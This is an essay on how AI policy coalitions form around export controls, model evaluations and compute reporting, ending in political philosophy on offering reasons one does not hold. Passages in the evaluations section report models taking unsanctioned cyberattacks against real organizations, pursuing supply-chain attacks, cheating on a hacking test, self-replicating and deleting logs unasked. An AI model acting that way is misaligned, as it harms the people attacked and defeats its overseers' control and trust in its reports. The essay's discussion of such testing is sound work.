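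One would expect the sharpest split over limits on American developers. FDD (2026) describes an unusual case from June 2026, in which Anthropic released its model Fable, reportedly a safer version of its model Mythos, without taking part in the government's new voluntary testing scheme. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. It later canceled the controls.

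So officials used a tool they had built against China to restrain an American company. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, found this remarkable because the administration had said for two years that AI shouldn't be regulated. People who fear AI itself might have welcomed the restraint, but it restricted access by nationality, as export law does. Limiting a model to American users doesn't make it safe if the danger is that it might act on its own.

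The blogger Scott Alexander has an argument meant to persuade hawks to accept domestic safety rules. As *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases it, safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model, while selling chips to China could shrink America's advantage in computing power from about thirtyfold to 1.7-fold. Someone who opposes safety rules for fear of losing to China, but supports chip sales, therefore seems inconsistent. If the figures are right, this is a fair argument on the hawk's own terms, though it only gives hawks a reason to mind safety rules less, not a reason to want them.

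### Are export controls "AI safety"?

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* is a reply to Zilan Qian's post *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. According to the reply, Qian's central claim is that Americans who conflate export controls with AI safety damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. She describes American researchers who told Chinese people about their work on the controls and assumed they would approve, or even help. She explains the mistake with the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that what people think depends on their position in the world.

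The reply accepts these stories and most of Qian's advice but disagrees about the cause. It says the researchers reasoned that everyone wants to avoid extinction and that the spread of AI makes extinction more likely, so everyone should support controls that slow the spread. In its view, they forgot to ask who would still have the chips. People can agree that only a few should hold powerful AI and disagree completely about who, and American researchers tend to assume that those few will be American.

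The writer still thinks that the controls count as AI safety policy because they affect existential risk, and that their mixed support helps explain why people see them purely as national security policy. The writer would also broaden "AI safety" to include human rights abuses that people commit with AI.

I think Qian and the reply are partly addressing different questions. The reply classifies a policy by its effects, and by that standard a hawk can promote AI safety without caring about it. Qian seems more concerned with what listeners infer from the label. If an American says "this is for AI safety", a Chinese researcher will hear a claim about motive, and will notice that most of the votes came from people who say they want to beat China. Both can be right, but widening the term to cover repression makes Qian's problem worse, since Chinese officials would then have grounds to think that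 "safety" includes criticism of their government.

The exchange also shows that giving different audiences different reasons is difficult, because each audience can find out what the others were told. An advocate who talks to Congress about beating China and to people in Shanghai about shared survival should expect the people in Shanghai to know about both. The day after Amodei published the January essay, an influential WeChat account summarized it for readers in mainland China. The summary was faithful and even admiring, despite Amodei's support for the controls. That is one article, but it suggests that Chinese readers can take a safety argument seriously from someone who openly wants to restrict China's access to chips.

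### Could the controls make a catastrophe more likely?

Some people who fear AI itself think the controls are a mistake. One of them, the Effective Altruism Forum user alesziegler, argues that if superhuman AI may be close, the world needs an international pause. A pause requires the United States and China to trust each other, and alesziegler sees chip controls as a hostile act in exactly the area where they need that trust.

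The controls could make the American and Chinese governments less willing to sign a deal on AI. China is unlikely to accept permanent inferiority in AI, so any deal would probably have to set the same ceiling for both countries. But the better the controls work, the further ahead America gets, and the more it would have to give up under an equal ceiling. The writer wonders whether this is why the superpowers agreed on nuclear arms treaties only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

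The same writer has another argument that doesn't depend on AI being close. Countries avoid starting wars partly because they don't want to become outcasts that can't trade normally. If the United States restricts trade with a country as if it were already an outcast, that country has less to lose by going to war. The writer calls the argument abstract and isn't very confident in it. It also seems weaker to me, because China still has an enormous amount of ordinary trade to lose.

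Others reach similar conclusions from different premises. In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Sun (2026) argues that a shortage of resources drives China to acquire AI capabilities by other means, and that tighter controls deepen the shortage. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that if the two countries discuss AI only as rivals, they may miss one of the few areas where they can still cooperate.

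*Export Controls Are AI Safety* answers that controls and engagement interfere with each other somewhat but can coexist, because different organizations carry them out. The American government and the research institute RAND work on controls, while groups such as METR and Concordia talk to Chinese counterparts. The division is not complete, since RAND also published *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that called engagement with China especially important. Still, talks have continued under the controls. In March 2026, researchers from the American group Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the two countries regulate advanced AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

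The writer compares chips to nuclear weapons, where it is best to stop other countries from getting the bomb and also cooperate with them on reactor safety, but if only one is possible, stopping them is better. This doesn't refute alesziegler's main point. Meetings between scholars are far from a treaty, and their continuing doesn't show that governments are as willing to make a deal as they would have been otherwise.

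Another answer is that a deal was never likely. alesziegler quotes someone who thinks export controls "seem great in Plan B/C worlds" and that these worlds are much more likely than "Plan A worlds". Plan A is a strong international agreement. In Plans B and C there is no such agreement, and safety depends on the leading country or company having a large enough lead to slow down and be careful.

In an invented example that shows how much this matters, the chance of a catastrophe is 5% with a deal, 18% with controls but no deal, and 20% with neither, and the controls halve the chance of a deal.

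| Chance of a deal without controls | Risk without controls | Risk with controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 17.4% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 16.1% |

With these figures, the controls help if the original chance of a deal was below about 24% and do harm if it was higher. When a deal was already unlikely, the controls could not reduce its chances by much. A smaller effect on diplomacy or a larger benefit when there is no deal would favor the controls.

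Without a deal, the controls lower the risk only if they stop careless developers abroad or if American developers use the extra time to be careful. A hawk who wants the American lead in order to go faster can support every control in the defense bill and still cancel the benefit Dana hoped for.

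## Evaluations and compute reporting: what each reason asks for

Supporters of evaluations have to face their disagreements earlier than supporters of chip controls do, because somebody must decide what to test before there are any results. With chip controls, supporters can put off many of their disagreements until someone applies for a license.

### What to test

Suppose a tester tells a model to break into a mock company network. A tester worried about cyberattacks gives it good tools and plenty of computing time, and tries to get past its safeguards as a criminal would. One worried about loss of control also watches for actions nobody asked for, such as an attack on a machine outside the exercise. A model that hacks very well but stays within its instructions would mostly alarm people worried about cyberattacks, while one that hacks poorly but deletes the logs unasked would mostly alarm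 those worried about loss of control.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests both what models can do and what they are inclined to do. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on tests of self-replication (copying themselves to other machines) rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Those tests measure ability, and the institute had not yet seen models try to replicate spontaneously. In September 2026, it published a test of inclination. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

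Worry about foreign models leads to other tests. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of them gave harmful answers 94% of the time when testers used standard tricks for getting around safeguards, while comparable American models did so 8% of the time. CAISI also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, which someone worried only about bioweapons would have little reason to measure.

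People who worry about discrimination and consumer harm may not want to test the most powerful models at all. The Consumer Federation of America's *Veterans and Consumer Groups to White House* (2025) asks for tests of the systems that help the government allocate veterans' care, screen airport travelers and review retirees' benefits. Even a simple system can wrongly cut off someone's pension. A tester would have to check the system's errors in the office that uses it, and see whether they affect some groups more than others.

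Taken separately, the four worries suggest roughly the following schemes.

| Worry | What to look for | Who tests | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | Evading oversight, self-replication, exceeding the task | Outside experts, with access before the developer uses the model internally | Contain the model or stop training it |
| **Weapons and cyberattack** | The most a malicious user could achieve | Security agencies, partly in secret | Better safeguards, limited access, time for defenders to prepare |
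| **Foreign models** | Backdoors, weak safeguards, propaganda, distance behind American models | A government body, with or without the developer's help | Warnings, or a ban on official use |
| **Discrimination and consumer harm** | Errors and unequal treatment in actual use | The agency or company using the system, and its regulator | Stop using the system and correct its decisions |

### After a bad result

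The last column is more difficult than the others. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to be covered. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. No model fails under this scheme, so even a very dangerous one still goes on sale after defenders have had some time with it.

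That makes sense against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before criminals find them. It makes much less sense if the danger is the model itself, since the scheme's main remedy is to give the model to more people.

Other proposals would make testing compulsory, but that may not change much. Under a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026, CAISI would be the government's evaluator. It couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million.

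Rasser wants an agency with remedies between ignoring a problem and banning a model. He has in mind the export order against Anthropic, which followed a report that Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and the public lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. Under his scheme, a narrow flaw might require only a patch and some monitoring, while a serious one could lead to restricted access or an emergency order.

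These remedies suit misuse better than loss of control. A patch can close a hole that criminals use, but monitoring works less well on a model that may try to evade it. A review 30 days before release comes late if the developer has already used the model in its own research.

### What the renamed institutes went on testing

On February 14, 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work wouldn't change.

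Critics doubted this. UKAuthority reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, thought the government was turning away from safety toward national security. The AI Now Institute saw a turn toward using AI in defense.

Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with these risks. So the official case for the renamed institute included loss of control, though the press release didn't list it among its examples.

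The institute's later publications support what he said. It kept testing for loss of control while doing more work on hacking and crime. In the spring of 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of self-replication tests, and a paper on controlling AI agents that might be misaligned. That November it described its tests of three Claude models for misalignment. In 2026 it published a test of whether agents can break out of the closed environments used for testing, and another of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. It also announced grants for 60 alignment projects.

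During what the institute called a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In October the institute published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. Someone who had asked only for hacking tests would also have learned something about loss of control, but this depended on the testers investigating what had gone wrong.

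Kyle said that other parts of the department dealt with discrimination and that the institute had never focused on it. No title or summary on the institute's blog mentions discrimination, before or after the renaming, which supports his second point. People who wanted the institute to work on discrimination had more reason to be disappointed than people who feared AI itself.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs it toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", examples that don't include loss of control. The statement has CAISI look for "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries but sets no such task for American ones. It also gives CAISI a job unusual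 for a product-testing laboratory, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

People who had wanted an institute disagreed about what this change meant. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

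CAISI has published some work that bears indirectly on loss of control. It examined how models cheat on its tests and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had three times solved a hacking challenge by finding the answer online. This matters to a security official because cheating makes a model look more skilled than it is, while Dana would care because the model found a way around what its testers wanted. Rasser counts more than 40 CAISI evaluations, so the published work may not be typical. Judging by what is public, Carvao's complaint fits the American institute better than the British one.

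### Two agreements in May 2026

On May 4, 2026, the New York Times published an opinion piece by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they called for tighter chip export controls and mandatory safety audits, and wrote that they "disagree on plenty".

They also gave their common reason in the opening, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026). They wrote that AI "poses immediate risks to national security" and that the United States was competing with authoritarian powers to control its future. This is close to what Sunstein describes, because two people with different politics gave one modest explanation that both accepted and told readers they differed on other things.

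The audits suit a mixed coalition well. Ball and Buchanan wanted independent expert bodies, overseen by the government, to audit developers' "safety claims and processes". These auditors would check whether a company did what it said it would do, including any testing for loss of control it had promised, so Congress would not have to decide how likely loss of control is. The weakness is that auditors have little to check if a company makes few commitments.

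The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* attacked the piece as a disguised request from Anthropic for rules that would burden its smaller competitors. Its main evidence was that Buchanan advises Anthropic and that the piece relied on Anthropic's account of what its Mythos model could do. The piece itself had disclosed Buchanan's role, which didn't prevent the accusation but gave readers a fair chance to judge it. The objection that audits cost small companies proportionally more would apply no matter who had proposed them.

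Two weeks later, more than 60 of Trump's allies sent him a letter, organized by the group Humans First, asking him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful models before release. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that the signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and around three dozen church leaders. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for AI regulation.

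The signatories gave many reasons. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, they named risks to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, elections, biosecurity and the military, and also mentioned children, workers and the American "way of life". In the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026), they complained of "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, and compared advanced AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, which the government already controls. They didn't mention AI escaping human control in any of these passages.

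Everyone who signed could support "government approval", but officials would need criteria for granting it. Suppose a model gives no help with bioweapons or hacking but could replace a million office workers. Bannon has warned for more than a year that AI could devastate employment, so he might want officials to refuse it. A signatory who cared only about security would have no reason to refuse it. The letter's comparison with aircraft doesn't help, because regulators don't refuse to certify an airplane over job losses in other industries.

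Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even White House officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval. The executive order two weeks later accordingly provided for voluntary testing and stated that nothing in that part of it authorized a mandatory license. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but said that voluntary frameworks weren't enough.

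### Reporting duties since 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 2024 proposal kept that threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23.

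Like the proposal, the order relied on the Defense Production Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security never finished its rule, and the duty ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union has the widest duty now in force. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations in training. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", which covers threats to public safety and fundamental rights. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice that many large developers have signed names four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

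California passed SB 53 as a successor to SB 1047, the bill whose mildness had puzzled Soares. The new law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must report serious incidents, including a loss of control that injures or kills someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Large developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require developers to announce training runs. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

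State laws like these face federal opposition. Lathrop GPM notes that Trump signed an order on federal preemption of state AI laws in December 2025.

### A model between two thresholds

A developer can estimate the computation needed to train a model by multiplying the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns) by the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words it learns from), and then by six. The six is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to improve it.

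For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was about this size. The developer would have to notify the European Commission but would have no duties under California's law or the 2023 order. To reach 10^26 operations with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens.

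Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion for each token would need 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It would be below both thresholds, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

In a letter to Trump that May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed dollar thresholds instead, covering any developer that spends $100 million a year on computing power for training its most advanced models or earns $500 million a year from AI. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour (plausible figures, but only assumptions), training the 400-billion-parameter model takes 25 million chip-hours and costs $50 million. The developer would be covered if it trained two such models in a year.

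### Which threshold, and who reads the reports

Someone who fears loss of control mainly wants to hear about the most capable models, before training starts if possible. That favors a threshold near the frontier, such as 10^26, which also keeps the number of reports small enough for a small office to read. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so models that a fixed threshold was meant to cover will gradually fall below it. The same person could therefore reasonably prefer 10^25.

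Fear of weapons is a reason for an even lower threshold, at least for specialized models. A model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help someone make a virus more dangerous, which is why the 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 for biology. A threshold of 10^26 is enough for a defense planner who wants to know which companies could supply the armed forces. Computing power is almost irrelevant to discrimination, since a small program that sorts job applications can treat people unfairly.

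Who should read the reports also depends on the reason for requiring them. A defense planner would want to keep them secret, because a rival could learn from them what American companies are building. Someone worried about loss of control needs them to reach a person who can tell when a training run looks dangerous and has the power to stop it. They might also want to share some reports with other governments, including China's, which the defense planner would oppose. Consumer groups need the reports to be public, because people who are harmed need to find out about it.

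The legal basis for reporting can narrow what officials learn. In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the administration's focus on hacking, asked it to add weapons, and listed self-replication, deception and evasion of oversight as "additional areas of interest". But its proposal for reporting under the Defense Production Act covered only hacking and weapons, arguing that these matter to national defense. In 2024, the Bureau had proposed using the same statute to collect self-replication results. Under the narrower version, a developer that found its model copying itself would not have to tell officials.

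The same letter asked for classified reports to Congress and a public catalogue of test methods and findings, with trade secrets and dangerous details left out of the catalogue. The administration instead kept the framework for the voluntary reviews confidential, and in September a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to publish it.

### Does security language help or hurt regulation?

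Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that officials and companies cite national security mostly to get rid of rules. They claim that the United States must beat China and should therefore drop safety rules, which would slow it down. In 2025, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which didn't pass, warned that the country would lose to China without it. OpenAI and Google used similar language when they advised the government on AI policy.

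If Abiri is right, advocates who talk only about China may be strengthening the argument their opponents will use against the next safety rule. An aide whom Dana has persuaded to think of AI as a race could support chip controls and oppose mandatory testing for the same reason.

Abiri accepts security as the goal but argues that deregulation fails to provide it. Leads in AI are short, he says, and a country without safeguards makes it easier for enemies to get tools for cyberattacks and bioweapons. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open models matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers keep working during a 30-day review, and Rasser expects most of the review to run alongside the tests they already do. If they did stop work for the full 30 days, they would lose between a seventh and a quarter of a four-to-seven-month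 lead.

The other side has also accused people of using security as a pretext. When Lutnick announced CAISI, he said that people had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", although he also told CAISI to work on national security.

Advocates reply that security language has won them a hearing in Washington when nothing else did. In February 2025 Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". By May 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration was reconsidering. In June it issued an order on testing, which it justified on national security grounds.

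But Platformer credits a new AI model, Mythos, with the change, and security language alone had failed before. Biden's reporting duty rested on a defense statute and still didn't last. It seems more likely that Mythos frightened officials, and that talking about security gave them an acceptable way to admit it. Other arguments have also worked elsewhere. The European Union got a broader reporting duty by talking about systemic risk, and California's law is openly about catastrophe.

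People who use security language can also talk openly about loss of control. In April 2026 a retired FBI agent, a former Pentagon AI official and a researcher on China traveled to Shanghai and Beijing specifically to discuss it. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how the three presented it partly as a problem for intelligence agencies, which have decades of practice at spotting early signs of a crisis. They told Chinese officials as well as Americans that it was "one of the most consequential risks of our time".

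## Offering people reasons you do not hold

Dana believed the military argument she gave the aide, though it wasn't her main one. Other advocates use arguments they think are weak or even wrong, because the listener finds them convincing. Political philosophers have long debated whether reasons that some of a law's supporters reject can justify it to other people. Most of their examples involve religious reasons, an important difference from AI policy, where the reasons are mostly about facts.

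### One reason for everyone, or a reason for each

Many liberal philosophers think that because laws coerce people, respecting those people requires that each of them have sufficient reason to accept the law. They usually limit this requirement to "reasonable" people, but disagree about who counts as reasonable. A law has a consensus justification if everyone has the same reasons to accept it. For example, a law requiring airlines to inspect their engines has one if everyone can accept that the inspections prevent crashes and are worth the higher fares.

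A convergence justification gives people different reasons for the same policy, and there may be no single reason they all accept. In *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, Billingham gives the example of a guaranteed income for the long-term unemployed. A follower of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick might support it because the unemployed would otherwise be worse off than if nobody had ever claimed any property. A follower of Rawls might support it because it helps the worst off, and a Christian because the Bible tells people to help the poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares convergence to a trade of apples for bananas, where each person has their own reason to trade and doesn't need to know the other's.

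Convergence seems to justify giving different audiences different reasons for the same policy. On the consensus view, citizens should offer each other reasons that all can accept, and shouldn't support a law if they have no such reason for it. Billingham thinks convergence removes both duties. An advocate could then talk to a hawk about the Chinese army and to a human rights campaigner about surveillance without looking for a reason both accept.

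Rawls disagreed. He wanted citizens to have a shared basis for justifying their institutions, and said that giving justifications "to particular persons and groups here and there until all are covered" doesn't provide one. Lobbyists justify policies in much this way, but Rawls's rules about public reasons apply to judges, officials and candidates when they deal with fundamental questions, so a lobbyist discussing a chip bill in private doesn't break them.

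Convergence also demands more than a coalition can usually deliver, because the law has to be justified to its opponents too. Billingham's standard is that each person, after correcting any obvious mistakes, would prefer the law to having no law on the subject. A chip exporter might think the controls are useless against the Chinese army and bad for business. If that view survives correction, the controls aren't justified to the exporter, however many hawks and people like Dana support them. Billingham doesn't expect this standard to rule out most laws, since laws bring many benefits, but meeting it is clearly different from winning a vote.

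Dana can use a narrower part of convergence theory, the claim that she may treat her bill as justified to the aide by a reason she doesn't hold herself. She can't use the theory to show that the bill is legitimate just because a majority wants it for assorted reasons.

### Quong's principle

Jonathan Quong, who defends the consensus view in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), argues that nobody can make this claim sincerely. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, quotes his "principle of justificatory sincerity". Suppose Alf supports a law that Betty will also have to obey. Alf may endorse it only if he meets these conditions:

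1. He reasonably believes that he is justified in endorsing it.
2. He reasonably believes that Betty is justified in endorsing it.
3. In politics, he offers Betty only arguments that he reasonably believes she would be justified in accepting.

Betty must meet the same conditions with regard to Alf. In ordinary speech, people are sincere if they say only what they believe. Quong also requires Alf to believe something about the quality of Betty's reasons. Quong thinks this requirement distinguishes public reasoning from rhetoric and manipulation, and helps citizens treat each other as free and equal.

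The second condition is a problem for convergence. Suppose Alf supports the law only because of his religion, and Betty supports it only because of hers. Alf thinks Betty's religion is false. Her reasoning from it may be flawless, but Quong holds that justification requires sound premises as well as good inferences. Alf must therefore think that Betty has no real reason to support the law and isn't justified in endorsing it. Betty must think the same about him. So neither can sincerely endorse the law, even though both want it.

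That result is odd, but the worry behind it is serious. If Alf supports the law while thinking that Betty has no good reason to accept it, he seems content to let the state coerce her because she has made a mistake.

### Billingham's reply

Billingham keeps a sincerity requirement but weakens the second condition. Alf now only has to avoid believing that the law *cannot* be justified to Betty, rather than having to believe that she is justified in endorsing it. Billingham makes this change because citizens can hardly know whether each fellow citizen is justified in supporting a law.

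He then argues that Alf can think Betty's reason is false and still recognize it as a reason for her. In his example, Charles accepts the authority of the Torah and so believes it would be wrong for him to eat pork. Deborah rejects that authority and sees nothing wrong with his eating pork, but she can see that he has a reason not to, given what he believes.

Billingham calls a belief like this "openly justified", meaning that it follows from what the person already believes and values, once we correct obvious errors in their reasoning and add relevant information they could easily get. This is a compromise between taking people at their word, when they may be confused or badly informed, and asking what they would accept if they were perfectly rational and knew everything. The trouble with the second approach is that a perfectly informed Betty might have little in common with the real one,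 so an argument that would satisfy her might mean nothing to the real Betty, who has to obey the law.

Aristotle was justified in believing that the sun went around the earth, given the information he had. Billingham thinks Quong's demand for sound premises wrongly implies that Aristotle wasn't. Quong can accept that people are sometimes justified in this sense, but insists that sincerity concerns whether they are justified "full stop". Billingham replies that to respect people one has to start from their actual point of view. His reply is convincing about religion, where Deborah has no simple piece of evidence that would show Charles he is wrong.

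Billingham sets a limit on offering people reasons you do not hold, and this limit is important for AI policy. If a modern-day Aristotle believed that the sun went around the earth, it would be disrespectful to justify a law to him on that basis, because he could easily learn that it was false. Billingham also says that you manipulate someone if you support a law knowing that they accept it only because of false information. Under a similar rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a factual claim doesn't count as a reason if the evidence available to people implies that it is false.

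### Proposing a law and demanding obedience

Tyndal rejects Quong's conclusion for a different reason. He thinks consensus theorists confuse proposing a law with demanding that people obey it. Ari claims authority over Sky if he demands that she obey a law without caring whether she has any reason to accept it. But if he proposes the law and explains why he wants it, he is only telling her what he thinks, and she can say no. Tyndal sees no disrespect in that, even if Sky could never accept Ari's reasons. He also thinks it strange to say that Sky disrespects her fellow citizens by voting for a law they all want, merely because her reasons are religious.

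This argument works only if Sky can say no. Tyndal assumes that a proposal fails if even one citizen lacks sufficient reason to accept it, and he acknowledges that majority rule raises complications. Congress decides by majority, so if the chip bill passes, the exporter has to obey it whether or not anyone persuaded them. Dana is still making a proposal when she meets the aide, because the aide can turn her down, but she is proposing that the government make demands on other people.

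Tyndal thinks one advantage of letting people argue from their own religion or philosophy is that it brings their real views into public debate. His argument fits Dana badly here too, because she argued from the aide's concerns and left out her own.

Tyndal does think some arguments are manipulative. Suppose Ari tells Sky that her existing beliefs commit her to supporting a policy, even though he knows that those beliefs are poorly formed and that the policy doesn't follow from them. He is treating Sky as someone to persuade by any means necessary. Tyndal points out that this kind of manipulation has no special connection with religion. Someone could do the same with a reason that everybody shares, such as national security. If an aide has misread a chart of Chinese chip imports, an advocate who notices the mistake and builds on it is doing what Ari did.

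Tyndal allows people to rely on reasons that others don't share, but wants those reasons to meet shared standards of inference and evidence. He imagines a citizen who opposes a ban on littering because of an intuition that litter raises property values, helps the environment and never hurts anyone. Without shared standards of evidence, other citizens would have to accept this as reason enough to block the ban. Some convergence theorists, such as Kevin Vallier, judge a person's reasons by that person's own standards, which can include divine revelation. But on factual questions Billingham's position is close to Tyndal's, because he also adjusts people's beliefs to account for evidence they could easily get.

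### Reasoning from conjecture

Rawls allowed one way of arguing from premises the speaker doesn't accept, which he called reasoning from conjecture. The speaker starts from what they believe to be the listener's religion or philosophy and tries to show that someone who holds it can endorse a reasonable political conception of justice. For example, an atheist might suggest to a believer that religious toleration is a limit God sets on human liberty. The atheist offers this as something the believer could consistently say, without asserting it.

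Rawls held that conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative" (quoted in Wong 2018, *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*), so speakers have to explain their intentions openly and state that they don't assert the premises they are arguing from. Wong's example is a 2015 speech by Senator Bernie Sanders at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders, a secular Jew, quoted the Bible to argue that Christians should find extreme inequality intolerable, and told the students that he was neither a theologian nor an expert on the Bible. Wong adds that speakers should be open-minded, which includes being willing to give up their own view if the listener has a better argument.

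In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012), Schwartzman examines the practice at length and defends it against objections that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret someone else's beliefs. According to Clayton and Stevens, he discusses the worry that people who want a particular conclusion will interpret a religion in a biased way, perhaps unintentionally. He also suggests that outsiders can answer doubts about their credibility by describing their scholarly credentials. Schwartzman partly wanted to help the listener. Badano and Nuti, in *The limits of conjecture* (2019), say that he was concerned about the heavy personal burden that accepting public reason places on some religious citizens. An advocate who needs a vote has a less generous purpose, which makes Rawls's condition more important.

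Clayton and Stevens agree that anyone who deliberately hides their beliefs or intentions isn't properly reasoning from conjecture. But they worry that even an honest speaker can sound insincere or arrogant when saying, "I think your belief is false, but if I held it I would support this law." They would rather leave the persuading to people who share the listener's faith. Badano and Nuti are more pessimistic, and argue that few people can reason from conjecture effectively.

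In AI policy, the equivalent of a fellow believer would be a hawk who talks to other hawks. Dana could introduce the aide to a retired general who is mainly worried about the Chinese army. Outsiders should have less trouble being credible here than in religion, though, because people can learn about chip exports without spending years as hawks.

Dana believes the military argument, so she doesn't need conjecture to make it. If she doubted it, she could say, "I'm not convinced these chips would reach the Chinese army. You are, and if you're right, this bill would help." Scott Alexander's argument about safety rules can take the same conditional form. If beating China matters most, selling it chips does more damage than safety rules do. Someone can make that argument without wanting anyone to win a race, as long as they don't pretend to want that.

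### When the reason is a factual claim

People can share all the relevant values and still disagree about a law because they disagree about its effects. Rawls describes a debate in Virginia in 1784 and 1785 about whether to establish the Anglican Church. Patrick Henry argued that Christian knowledge corrects people's morals and preserves the peace. James Madison mainly disputed that public order required an established church. He noted that colonies without one, such as Pennsylvania, had prospered, and that early Christianity had been strong despite the Roman Empire's hostility. A listener could accept either argument without changing religion, but needed to know whether established churches kept the peace.

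Most arguments for chip controls are like this. Rawls lists "the common defense" among the political values that citizens share, and hardly anyone objects to preventing mass death. But Dana and the aide might disagree about whether chips sold to Chinese companies would reach the Chinese army, whether the army needs them, or whether the controls would keep it from getting them. So the question is usually whether Dana may rely on a factual belief that the aide holds and she doesn't.

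Dana might well have a report in her bag about chips, whereas Deborah has no report that would settle whether the Torah is authoritative. Billingham's test adds information that a person could easily get, and hearing it from Dana is about the easiest way the aide could get it. The reply that worked for Deborah therefore protects Dana less the more Dana knows.

Another difference is that Charles gets to live by his faith whether or not the Torah has the authority he thinks it has. But if the aide supports a bill to hold back an army and the bill doesn't do that, the aide gets nothing they wanted from it.

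To separate the cases with invented numbers, suppose the aide would accept the bill's costs if the bill delayed a Chinese weapons program by an average of at least two months.

| Case | What Dana expects | What the aide expects |
|---|---|---|
| **Plainly false** | No delay, as a public report shows | A year's delay |
| **Disputed** | No delay, but experts disagree | A year's delay |
| **Unproven** | A one-in-four chance of a year's delay | No estimate yet |
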